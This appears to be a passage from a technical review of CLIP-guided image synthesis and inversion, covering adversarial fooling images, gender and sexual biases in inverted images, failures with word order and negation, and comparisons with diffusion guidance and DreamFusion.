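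The score then contains some of the information about realism that CLIP's original training left out. Ganz and Elad got realistic pictures from random pixels in 50 gradient steps, without augmentations. Their large model had an FID of 26.7 on COCO (lower is better), while a CLIPAG model of the same size reached 47.6 with augmentations and 82.0 without them.

Ordinary CLIP gave successful edits of photographs an average cosine similarity of 0.303 with their descriptions, and random noise 0.203. After an attack that changed each colour value of the noise by at most 2 of 255 levels, the noise scored 0.304, slightly above the edits. With the retrained model, the same kind of attack raised the noise's score only from 0.091 to 0.096, while the edits scored 0.202.

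Fifty steps is a short search, and a longer one might still find images that fool the retrained model, as happened when another team trained CLIP on its own fooling images. The improved pictures are also weaker evidence about ordinary CLIP than Croce and colleagues' pictures are. This retraining used captioned photographs and compared them with synthetic images, so it could teach the model new things about what pictures look like, which makes it closer to training a generator than to uncovering what CLIP already contained.

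### Words and pictures inside a vision-language model

The multi-scale search also works on models other than CLIP. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses it to search for images that match a word's representation inside the language part of a vision-language model, whose layers process image patches and words together. Earlier research had concluded that image and word representations align only in the middle or later layers.

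For a concept such as "Jupiter", the method works as follows:

1. It records the word's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for it, at one layer. It then subtracts the average activations of 100 other words, which leaves a direction specific to the concept.
2. It starts from a grey image and represents it by a weighted average of its patch activations at the same layer, after subtracting those of plain grey. Patches that fit the concept count more, and early in the search so do those near the centre.
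3. It adjusts a stack of grids for 600 steps to bring the two representations into line. As in Fort and Whitaker's method, it shifts the image by up to 56 pixels and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
4. It asks GPT-5, which played no part in the optimization, to name what the image shows.

The team tested over 100 concepts in seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They gave GPT-5 the category as a hint, for example by asking which animal it saw. GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70 percent of the seasons already at the first layer. Guessing would get about 25 percent for the four seasons, but very little for animals and activities. Nobody had trained Gemma specifically to align words and images at that layer.

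Without the hint, only animals did consistently well, at about 45 percent in the first and fifth layers. Wybitul and colleagues also say that many of the images GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for people to recognize. Some contained the concept's name instead of a picture of it, and the team did not count how many. The results are therefore good evidence that words and images share information in early layers, but weaker evidence that this information is visual.

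Recognition dropped to near zero in layers 15 and 20 for almost every category. In a separate test on photographs of apples and oranges, the representations of both words from about layer 15 to layer 22 were more similar to white noise than to any of the photographs. This may explain the drop, because a search that maximizes similarity in those layers is unlikely to produce a fruit, even with the grids and random shifts. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, did not have this problem in the fruit test, and its synthesized animals remained recognizable in the middle layers.

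GPT-5 almost never recognized famous people in pictures from any layer of Gemma, although Croce and colleagues obtained recognizable pictures of public figures from CLIP. The models and methods differ, and GPT-5 may also be reluctant to name people. Wybitul and colleagues point out that a recognizable picture is evidence that a model has a concept, but failing to find such a picture does not prove that the model lacks it.

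### What comes from CLIP and what comes from the priors

All of these methods rely on more than CLIP's score to get pictures. Kazemi and colleagues describe augmentations as image priors, and the grids are priors too, since both favour certain images regardless of the prompt. One might object that these additions produce the picture and that CLIP contributes little.

Changing only the prompt tests this objection. Fort and Whitaker's grids, shifts and noise contain no information about volcanoes or Cambridge, so if a new prompt produces a city instead of a volcano, the difference must come from CLIP. The priors can make an image smooth, but they can't determine which smooth image fits the word "volcano", so in this sense they reveal a concept that CLIP already has.

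This argument is weaker for some methods without a trained generator. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) also leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but its method searches a collection of captioned images for the caption closest to the prompt and starts from a blurred version of that caption's image. It then adds detail from coarse to fine, and an extra term keeps the result's embedding close to those of several real images related to the prompt. If the prompt mentions a castle and the starting image already shows a blurred castle, the finished picture is weaker evidence that CLIP could have provided the castle's shape.

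Even the general priors depended on people's judgment of what a good picture looks like. Researchers chose the grids and augmentations because they knew that plain pixel search gives noise and could see which additions helped. Much of the evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis is examples that Fort and Whitaker selected, so it doesn't show the success rate. They report that the method worked less well with some CLIP models, and they still needed a negative prompt to keep written words out of the pictures.

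D'Orazio and colleagues report measurements on 10,000 COCO captions. All the methods in the table leave CLIP's weights unchanged. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

| Method | CLIP score (higher fits the caption better) | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 61.4 | 140.1 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 22.7 | 161.8 |
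| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 36.9 | 121.6 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues | 38.6 | 72.5 |

A competing team ran this comparison, and its settings may not have suited Direct Ascent Synthesis. FID also penalizes pictures that are recognizable but stylized, so it does not directly measure whether people can tell what a picture shows. Still, all four values are far above the 12.2 reported for GLIDE, and the smaller number of pictures cannot explain so large a gap. Selected examples therefore suggest that these pictures are more realistic than they usually are.

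Kazemi and colleagues' method had by far the highest CLIP score of these methods, but its pictures were much further from photographs than those of D'Orazio and colleagues. CLIP can guide a suitably restricted search to recognizable pictures with good scores. But the score doesn't favour them over less realistic images, so the restrictions have to do that.

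## Stereotypes, unwanted associations and swapped roles in inverted images

Kazemi and colleagues developed their inversion method to find out what CLIP associates with a text. They gave it prompts that leave details unspecified, such as a person's gender, and looked at which details appeared in the optimized pictures. Pictures of successful students nearly always showed men, and the names of women celebrities often led to nudity. In one picture, the roles in the prompt were swapped, so that a big kitten chased a small dog instead of a big dog chasing a small kitten.

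### From a prompt to an inverted image

The search starts from random noise and looks for the image x that maximizes

average over A of cos( A(x), prompt ) − α · TV(x) − β · Σ|xᵢ|

where A is a random augmentation. At each step, the program makes a batch of altered copies of x. It rotates each copy by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and scales it to between 0.7 and 1.2 times its size. It also changes the colours of every copy and adds noise to about half of them. The last two terms are the penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels (TV, for total variation) and on large pixel values, with strengths α and β.

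A run takes 3,400 steps. For the first 900, the image is 64 by 64 pixels, so the search adjusts 12,288 values instead of the 150,528 in a full-size image. The program then enlarges the image to 128 by 128 pixels, and after step 1,800 to the full 224 by 224. The search therefore has to settle the broad layout before it can add fine detail. Fort and Whitaker's grids achieve this in a different way.

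Most of the pictures come from one of OpenAI's mid-sized models, and many are easy to recognize. The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced that scene, and "an interested person" produced someone with enlarged ears. The same procedure gave much poorer pictures with CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million captioned images than with one trained on OpenAI's 400 million. The comparison uses only a few examples, but it suggests that the augmentations and penalties alone do not create the pictures.

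### Gender in neutral prompts

Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for "A successful student in university", each from different noise, and used a second CLIP model to classify each one as "man" or "woman". It classified 98 as men. For a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic, it classified at least 97 images each as men, while it classified every image for a nurse, a kindergarten teacher or a midwife as a woman. When a prompt stated the gender, the classification matched it at least 98 percent of the time.

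CLIP seems to treat a person as male unless the text suggests a woman, whether or not the description is flattering. "A person with a low-paying job" gave 97 images of men, while "A person with a high-paying job" and "A thief, dangerous person, criminal" each gave 96. These results therefore don't show that CLIP associates men with success in particular.

Tests on photographs give mixed support for such a default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the plain label "person", and other faces with labels that named their race or gender. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports a similar test on three collections of faces. CLIP scored "a photo of a person" above "a photo of a white person" for 33 to 54 percent of white faces. In two of the collections, the plain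 caption scored higher much less often for the other groups, apparently including men. By that measure, CLIP has a white default but no clear male one.

The figure of 98 out of 100 is also a poor measure of how strong the association is. It shows that the preference is consistent, but even a slight preference can be consistent. Suppose the best picture of a male student has a cosine of 0.605 with the prompt and the best picture of a female student has 0.600. If CLIP had to choose between the two pictures, its scale of 100 would turn this difference into odds of only about 1.6 to 1. But a search that climbs toward the higher score could still end with a man almost every time.

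OpenAI's tests suggest that inversion exaggerates CLIP's association of crime with men. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the company's test of offensive labels on photographs of faces, CLIP assigned a crime-related label, such as "thief", to 16.5 percent of the men and 9.8 percent of the women. In a collection with equal numbers of both, about 63 percent of the people labelled this way would be men. For the inverted images of a thief, the figure was 96 percent.

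Agarwal and colleagues also gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. At a probability threshold of 4 percent, the top labels for both men and women were words such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. CLIP has these associations, but when it labels a real photograph, more fitting labels outweigh them. When an image is generated from a neutral prompt, there is no photograph to favor those labels, so a weak association can determine what the image shows.

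Another weakness is that the second CLIP model, used as the judge, also comes from OpenAI and may share the associations it was supposed to detect. If an inverted image showed a student of unclear gender, this model could classify the student as a man for the same reason that the first model's score favours men. It did recognize women when the prompt specified them, but those pictures probably contained stronger signs of gender. Human raters who could answer "unclear" would have given a better estimate.

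### Sexual images from harmless prompts

Some of the inverted images showed nudity that the prompt didn't call for, including several for "A successful female student in university". To measure how often this happens, Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine celebrities' names and ran them through Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which flags sexual content. They repeated this with CLIP models of the same size trained on two public collections, LAION-2B and the smaller LAION-400M. The table gives the average share of flagged images, with the lowest and highest rates for a single name in brackets.

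| Training data | Five women's names | Four men's names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 66.2% (9 to 94) | 14.0% (7 to 22) |
| LAION-400M | 36.8% (20 to 53) | 11.0% (3 to 19) |
| LAION-2B | 17.2% (6 to 43) | 10.5% (1 to 25) |

The difference between women and men is large for the first two models and much smaller for the third. Results for individual names also vary a great deal. One woman's name led to 9 flagged images with OpenAI's model and 50 with the LAION-400M model. With LAION-2B, one man's name had a higher rate than four of the five women's names.

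The checker is an unreliable measure of this difference because it is biased itself. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three widely used classifiers of sexual content and found that they wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, even when the pictures showed everyday activities. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports the same bias on artworks for two of three classifiers. Stable Diffusion's checker also flagged only 40 percent of the images that people had marked as unsafe in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), which covers violence and other harms as well as sexual content.

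A bias in the checker could explain part of the difference between women and men, but it less easily explains the differences between the rows. All three rows used the same names and checker, yet the average for women fell from 66.2 to 17.2 percent. However, the checker uses one of OpenAI's CLIP models to embed each image, then compares the result with the embeddings of a fixed list of concepts. Images optimized for another OpenAI model may transfer to it better than images optimized for a LAION model, which would inflate the rates in the first row. Comparing the two LAION models avoids this problem, and their rates for women still differ by a factor of two. This supports the view of Kazemi and colleagues that the rates depend on the contents of the training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion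 about bias in such encoders more generally.

Other evidence for the association does not depend on the checker or the search. Kazemi and colleagues searched a list of 11,913 common English words, names of body parts and obscenities for those whose text embeddings were closest to each name. For one of the women, the nearest words included many sexual terms. The lists for two men had swear words and stray abbreviations but far fewer sexual terms. For an ordinary photograph of the same woman, most of the nearest words described a face, but several of the first 200 were sexual. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), Wolfe and colleagues also found signs of sexual objectification in nine CLIP models trained on web data.

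More puzzlingly, the checker flagged the images from three separate attempts at "A beautiful landscape", although the 20 words nearest to the prompt were all harmless, such as "scenic", "peaceful" and "mountains". "The map of the African continent" and "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research" also produced flagged images. Most of the words nearest to the inverted landscape image itself were slurs and obscenities. Kazemi and colleagues take such results as a sign that OpenAI's training data contained a good deal of sexual material.

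The evidence from the landscape image doesn't fully support this conclusion. The search had optimized the image for a prompt whose closest word is "landscape", but that word is not among the 20 nearest to the image. Many of the obscenities on the list are rare compounds, and their embeddings may lie close to unnatural images of any kind, just as some photographs match unrelated captions. A list of the nearest words for an inverted image that the checker had not flagged would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. The evidence for the women's names is stronger because it includes text embeddings and a real photograph.

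### The kitten that chased the dog

For the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", Kazemi and colleagues got an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. They conclude that CLIP treats a prompt more like a set of words than a sentence, which other researchers call "bag of words" behaviour. One image can't show how often this happens. If CLIP scores both versions of the scene about equally, the search won't favour either, and other runs should sometimes produce the correct one.

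Larger tests on ordinary photographs support their reading. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave models a photograph and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP chose the right caption 61 percent of the time for verbs and 56 percent of the time for spatial relations. When the captions swapped the properties of two things, such as a crouched cat and an open door with an open cat and a crouched door, it was right 62 percent of the time.

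Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this weakness to the training task. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard tests of image search, and most models did only slightly worse. CLIP is trained on the same kind of search task. Its training batches rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different order, so it can reach a low loss just by recognizing which things are present. When the team added rearranged captions to the batches as wrong answers, the results improved considerably.

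In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) found a case in which CLIP is systematically wrong rather than at chance. They placed photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side and asked for the colour of one, with prompts such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple". With a single object, CLIP chose the right one of five colours 92.9 percent of the time. With two objects, it chose the right colour for 1.1 percent of the images and the other object's colour for 93.2 percent, for example calling a lemon purple when it was next to an eggplant.

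Yamada and colleagues explain this by what each word adds to the match. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, so adding "yellow" improves the match less than adding "purple", which also accounts for part of the eggplant. They tested this with pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, the word "lemon" no longer accounts for its colour, and neither colour should have an advantage. CLIP then chose the right colour 43.6 percent of the time and the other object's colour 51.7 percent.

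The same preference would affect image optimization. To raise the score for "a purple lemon", an optimizer could put an eggplant next to an ordinary lemon, much as it can write the word "iPod" instead of drawing one. Random crops and smoothness penalties would not prevent this, because an eggplant is a coherent object.

Further training can appear to solve the problem without solving it. Yamada and colleagues added a layer that processes image and text together and trained it on questions about photographs. Accuracy rose from 1.1 to 35.2 percent on naturally coloured pairs but fell from 43.6 to 21.6 percent on unnaturally coloured ones, where most answers named a colour that was not in the picture. The new layer had apparently learned that lemons are usually yellow, which gives the right answer only when the lemon in the picture is yellow.

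### Where the binding information is lost

When CLIP confuses who is chasing whom, its embeddings may not record which property belongs to which object, or they may record it but the information is lost when CLIP compares an image with a text. To find out which, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested each encoder on its own. For computer-generated scenes with two objects, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the colour of a particular object from the embedding. They tested the probe on scenes with combinations of objects and colours that were not in its training data.

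| Test | Simple shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or other attribute read from image embeddings (chance 12%) | 96% | 95% |
| The same, read from text embeddings (chance 12%) | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP's choice between the right caption and a swapped one (chance 50%) | 56% | 50% |

The probes were almost always right, while CLIP's own comparison was close to guessing. Probes can pick up a lot of incidental information from an embedding with hundreds of numbers, so chance is not the fairest baseline for them. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognize attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders still reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for texts. Probes on CLIP's embeddings do clearly better, so the embeddings must contain real information about binding. Linear probes may underestimate how much, since *Formalizing the Binding Problem*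 (2026) reports that more flexible probes recover more.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes a search for a text that matches a given text embedding, the counterpart of image inversion. The search recovered many of the original words but not their order. The probes suggest that the text embedding contains information about word order, so the order may have been lost in the search rather than in the text encoder.

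If the information is present on both sides, a small correction might be enough to align them. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained one matrix, W, to multiply the text embedding before the comparison, using swapped captions as wrong answers:

score = image · (W × text)

On new scenes, the share of correct choices rose from 58 to 95 percent for the shapes and from 50 to 94 percent for the animals. On photographs with the captions of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, accuracy rose from 63 to 82 percent for relations but only from 63 to 69 percent for attributes. A linear correction may not be enough for photographs, or the training captions may have been less suitable than the orderly descriptions of artificial scenes. The correction also made the model slightly worse at classifying single objects.

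Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, investigated why the two encoders do not align. They found that a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of one vector for each object, so subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives nearly the embedding of the changed scene. The difficulty is in how CLIP combines "red" and "cube" into the vector for a red cube. The team trained small networks to predict scene embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on new combinations. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for CLIP's image encoder they contained the right objects less than 20 percent of the time.

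CLIP therefore seems to learn many combinations separately instead of applying a general rule. The image encoder and the text encoder can each be consistent in how they represent combinations and still not match each other, particularly on combinations that were rare in training. Uselis and colleagues showed that CLIP's design does not make this inevitable. They trained similar pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, and the encoders learned to bind properties correctly in new combinations once the training data included enough of the possible objects. This took about half of the objects when there were 400, and about 30 percent when there were 2,500 or more.

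For the dog and the kitten, this means the fault lies in the comparison between image and text. CLIP's image embedding may well record which animal is bigger, but inversion uses only the embedding's cosine similarity with the prompt, on which that information has little effect. A more thorough search would therefore not help. Maximizing the corrected score might help, but Koishigarina and colleagues used it only to match existing images with captions.

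### Prompts that say "no"

Colton and colleagues asked Big Sleep for a palace with no windows, and none of the 25 pictures was good enough to show people. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested how CLIP handles negation when matching descriptions to existing photographs. CLIP had to choose the correct description from four, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On one collection of photographs, it was right 82 percent of the time when the correct description stated what the image included, but only 3 percent of the time when the correct description stated what was missing.

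CLIP-like models often chose descriptions that denied something visible in the image, as a model that ignored the word "not" would. Given a photograph of a dog with no car, such a model would choose the wrong description, "This image does not include a dog", over the correct one, "This image does not include a car", because the photograph shows a dog. Larger models did no better, and neither did two newer types of model. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models that generate answers about images and found that they also had trouble with negation.

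As with binding, CLIP's text encoder contains more information than the comparison uses. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the encoder's internal activations to distinguish 4,000 captions from negated versions of them. The classifier was at least 99 percent accurate at the fourth layer. That alone proves little, because detecting words such as "no" and "without" would be enough. The team then shifted the activations in the direction the classifier had found and used the result to search 25,000 photographs. A search counted as successful if a separate vision-language model judged that the top photograph fitted the query and lacked the unwanted thing. The shift raised the success rate from 44.9 to 54.3 percent, slightly above that of a CLIP model trained further on 12 million examples with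 negation.

A single vector can favour a palace without windows over a palace with them, although *SpaceVLM* (2025) argues that no amount of further training can make a single embedding represent negation. The argument is partly right, because images without windows include beaches, cats and faces, and no one direction is close to all of them. The negative prompts that makers of CLIP art used show how one vector can still prefer the windowless palace. They score an image by its cosine with "palace" minus w times its cosine with "windows". Cosines of vectors of length one are dot products, so this score ranks images exactly as the single vector palace − w · windows would. CLIP's text encoder could in principle output such a vector for "a palace with no windows", but its training gave it little reason to, because captions seldom mention what a picture lacks.

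## Guiding diffusion models with CLIP, and the human verdict

Diffusion models gave CLIP-guided synthesis a much stronger prior than BigGAN or VQGAN had, and the images became far more coherent. But when OpenAI asked people in December 2021 to compare CLIP guidance with a method that doesn't use CLIP, people preferred the other method, even though CLIP guidance had raised the CLIP score more.

### Crowson's program and a CLIP trained on noise

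In 2021, after VQGAN+CLIP, Katherine Crowson released a program that used the public CLIP model to guide a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Nichol and colleagues report that this approach usually needed a carefully designed set of augmentations and extra losses to produce recognizable pictures. They suspected this was because CLIP was trained on ordinary web images, while the picture is noisy or blurred during most of the sampling.

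For GLIDE, their own diffusion model, they therefore trained new CLIP models on images with added noise. The image encoder receives the noisy image xₜ and the noise level t, and otherwise learns the usual matching task. At each sampling step, the diffusion model predicts an average μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner picture. CLIP guidance shifts the average:

new average = μ(xₜ, c) + s · Σ(xₜ, c) · ∇score(xₜ, c)

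where c is the caption, ∇score is the direction in pixel space that raises the CLIP score fastest, and s is the guidance scale set by the user. The formula needs the gradient for the noisy picture at that step, and a CLIP that has learned only from clean pictures has no reason to supply it correctly.

To test their suspicion, Nichol and colleagues used one of the noise-trained CLIP models to guide an ImageNet diffusion model, without augmentations or extra losses. They judged the pictures at least as good as those from Crowson's program. But the test also changed other things. The pictures started at 64 by 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model, trained on captioned images, enlarged them and could have added realistic detail.

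### Guidance without CLIP

The rival method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. It uses only the diffusion model. During part of the training, the model receives an empty text in place of some captions (20 percent of them in GLIDE's case), so it learns to predict the noise in a picture both with and without a description. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

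guided prediction = ε(xₜ, no text) + s · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, no text)]

where ε is the predicted noise. With s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the caption. With s = 3, the value that worked best for GLIDE, the sampler goes three times as far from the prediction without text.

With perfect models, CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance would push the picture in the same direction. A perfectly trained CLIP score would equal log [p(image | text) / p(image)] plus a constant for each text. The difference between a perfect diffusion model's predictions with and without the text would point along the gradient of that same logarithm, apart from a factor that depends on the noise level. Any difference in the results therefore has to come from errors in what the models learned.

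One reason to expect larger errors from CLIP is that its training rewards correct comparisons between captions and images, and many different gradients are compatible with those comparisons. A diffusion model, by contrast, learns to predict the noise in every pixel, which amounts to learning the directions that guidance uses.

### What people preferred

Nichol and colleagues first compared classifier-free guidance and CLIP guidance using automatic metrics, at many guidance scales. Classifier-free guidance did better or nearly as well on measures of realism and variety, but CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much more. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial images for the CLIP model that computed the score, so they asked people to judge the images.

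Raters saw two pictures and chose the one that matched the caption better or, in a separate test, the one that looked more photorealistic. If neither was clearly better, each method received half a win. The team had already used such ratings to find the best scale for each method, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. In every condition, the diffusion model also received the caption. The results are Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players:

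| Guidance | Match with caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

Only the differences between Elo scores matter. If two methods have scores A and B, the expected share of wins for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Classifier-free guidance is 155.9 points ahead of CLIP guidance on photorealism, which corresponds to winning about 71 percent of comparisons. It is 81.6 points ahead on matching the caption, which corresponds to about 62 percent. The CLIP score therefore ranked the methods in the wrong order even for caption matching, which is what it is meant to measure.

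CLIP guidance still scored 135.5 points higher than no guidance on matching the caption. That implies it would win about 69 percent of comparisons, so part of the gain in CLIP score reflected a better match that people could see. On photorealism it would win only about 52 percent, too close to even to mean much. These percentages come from scores fitted to all the pairings together, so the raw counts may differ slightly.

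The human verdict does not establish what was wrong with the CLIP-guided pictures. Nichol and colleagues guided them with a noise-trained CLIP and scored them with one of the public CLIP models. The specks in near-blank images hardly worked on a second CLIP model, so something less fragile probably raised the score here, such as visible features that several CLIP models score too highly. The guide may also simply have learned less. Classifier-free guidance draws on everything a 3.5-billion-parameter model learned about captions, while the noise-trained CLIP was a smaller network that worked on small pictures.

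### Is classifier-free guidance an attack too?

Ho and Salimans had worried about the same problem with image classifiers. People also make adversarial images by following a classifier's gradient, and the usual measures of picture quality rely on classifiers, so classifier guidance might improve those measures without improving the pictures. Classifier-free guidance uses no classifier gradient. Ho and Salimans add that the difference between the two noise predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, because nothing in the network's design forces its predictions to be the gradient of a single function. They conclude that their method cannot be interpreted as a gradient attack on a classifier.

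The argument holds for attacks on a separate classifier, but guidance could still exploit the diffusion model's own errors. Ho and Salimans derived the formula from an implicit classifier, which Bayes' rule would give if the diffusion model were perfect. Multiplying the difference between the predictions also multiplies any error in it. In their experiments with ImageNet categories, strongly guided pictures had saturated colours and varied less.

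Beyond very slight guidance, their two measures of image quality also moved in opposite directions. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier assigns each picture confidently to one category and the pictures cover many categories. It rose from 53.7 without guidance to 260.2 at the strongest setting, equivalent to s = 5. FID, which is lower for pictures closer to real photographs, improved from 1.8 to 1.55 with very slight guidance and then worsened to 26.2. Much of that worsening may reflect lost variety rather than worse individual pictures. Still, a classifier-based score can keep rising while the pictures as a group become less like photographs, even when guidance doesn't use a classifier's gradient.

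Another option is to improve the classifier. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy. They trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images that they had also altered adversarially, then used it to guide a diffusion model. Raters compared 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made with the same category and random seed. Most raters with a preference chose the new classifier's picture in 61.5 percent of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5 percent. Individual answers were closer, with 40.4 percent for the new classifier, 32.4 percent for the ordinary one, and the rest expressing no preference.

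Kawar and colleagues left CLIP guidance to future work, but their result suggests that some of its weakness comes from CLIP's gradients rather than from guiding with a separate model. Retraining CLIP's image encoder to resist small adversarial changes had a similar benefit without a generator.

### What the diffusion model left unrepaired

GLIDE could put a bow tie and a birthday hat on a corgi and give each the right properties, which smaller versions of the model often failed to do. It still failed on "a mouse hunting a lion", "a car with triangular wheels" and "an illustration of a cat that has eight legs". It made these pictures with classifier-free guidance, without using CLIP's score. CLIP often misses changes such as swapping the hunter and the prey in a caption, but a generator with its own text encoder can also have trouble with unusual roles.

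Stereotypes also appeared in images made without CLIP. Nichol and colleagues trained a small version of GLIDE after filtering out images of people. It produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and it tended to produce church-like buildings for "a religious place". Classifier-free guidance strengthened the tendency toward churches. This makes sense because the method exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures with a caption from pictures in general, including features that are common in those pictures but not required by the caption.

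CLIP could also steer the filtered model toward content outside its training. When the public CLIP guided it toward "a happy person", some of the results had face-like objects. A strong prior makes such images harder to produce, but CLIP can still introduce content that the generator's developers tried to leave out.

### From Dream Fields to DreamFusion

Methods for generating three-dimensional objects went through a similar change. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) represented an object by a small network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. At each step, the program rendered the object from a random direction and adjusted the network to raise that view's CLIP score. There was no suitable generator of 3D objects to restrict the search.

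When the program optimized only the CLIP score, it filled the view with half-transparent floating material that scored well with CLIP but looked wrong to people. Jain and colleagues then rewarded empty space, placed the object in front of random backgrounds and confined it to a cube. With these restrictions and a better network, the share of objects matched to the right caption rose from 31 to about 60 percent, as measured by a separate CLIP model that was not used in the search.

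Scoring used a different model from the search because the search model gave inflated results. The table shows how often each judge picked the right caption. LiT is a model that was trained on the same task as CLIP but with a different collection of captioned images.

| Model used in the search | Judge: CLIP, larger patches | Judge: CLIP, smaller patches | Judge: LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
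| CLIP, larger patches | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP, smaller patches | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Each model scored the objects optimized for it higher than real photographs, but all the other judges scored them lower. Objects made with one CLIP model scored much higher with the other CLIP model than with LiT. The two CLIP models learned from the same data, so they probably share some mistakes, and a second CLIP model is only a partly independent judge.

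Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, kept the general approach but replaced CLIP with Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model from Google. Their program works as follows:

1. It renders the object from a random direction and adds a known amount of random noise, ε, to the picture.
2. Imagen predicts the noise, given the prompt and classifier-free guidance.
3. The program subtracts ε from the prediction. The remainder indicates how the picture should change to become more probable for the prompt.
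4. It adjusts the object so that the rendered view changes in that direction.

To compare the two targets, Poole and colleagues also ran a version of Dream Fields with their own 3D representation. The CLIP model used in the search matched 99.9 percent of the resulting objects to the right caption. A CLIP model not used in the search matched 78.6 percent, slightly more than for real photographs (77.1 percent) and DreamFusion's objects (75.1 percent), so optimizing against CLIP worked better by that measure.

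They then removed the colours and rendered only the shapes. The same CLIP model now recognized 1.3 percent of the Dream Fields objects, close to guessing, and 42.5 percent of DreamFusion's. A larger CLIP model recognized 1.4 and 58.5 percent. The Dream Fields search had put convincing colours on shapes that did not resemble the objects. Testing the coloured renders with a different CLIP model had not exposed this fault.

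The diffusion model only partly explains DreamFusion's better shapes. DreamFusion also varies the lighting, optimizes some views without colour, and adds phrases such as "back view" to the prompt, and each of these improved the geometry. The version without them got the highest CLIP score on renders of plain surface colour, although its bulldog had several faces. A dog with a face on every side can look right in each view, so CLIP scores can be too high even for objects that were not optimized against CLIP.

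DreamFusion needed a guidance weight of 100, far above GLIDE's setting. Its results are often too smooth and saturated, and they vary little between runs. It also sometimes painted a whole scene onto a flat surface. Replacing CLIP with a model of realistic pictures removed many of the artifacts, but pushing the search hard toward the new target can also distort the results.

Later work used CLIP to grade such objects. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) reports that how often CLIP retrieved the right caption correlated with people's ratings of objects made with DreamFusion's kind of loss. But in *TextMesh* (2023), the highest scores went to CLIP-Mesh, a method that optimizes objects with CLIP. It scored 99 to 100 percent on 35 prompts, compared with 94 to 97 percent for DreamFusion. CLIP's scores are more trustworthy for objects that were not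 optimized with CLIP.

### Choosing among finished pictures

CLIP can also improve results without its gradient, through a method called reranking. A generator makes many pictures for a prompt, and CLIP picks the one with the highest score. OpenAI did this with its first DALL-E, keeping the best of 256 pictures.

Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E, both with and without using CLIP to select DALL-E's pictures. With DALL-E's temperature (its randomness setting) at 0.85, people thought GLIDE matched the caption better in 80 percent of comparisons without selection and 69 percent with it. GLIDE's share on photorealism rose slightly with selection, from 84 to 87 percent. At a temperature of 1.0, GLIDE's caption share fell from 83 to 71 percent with selection, and its photorealism share barely changed.

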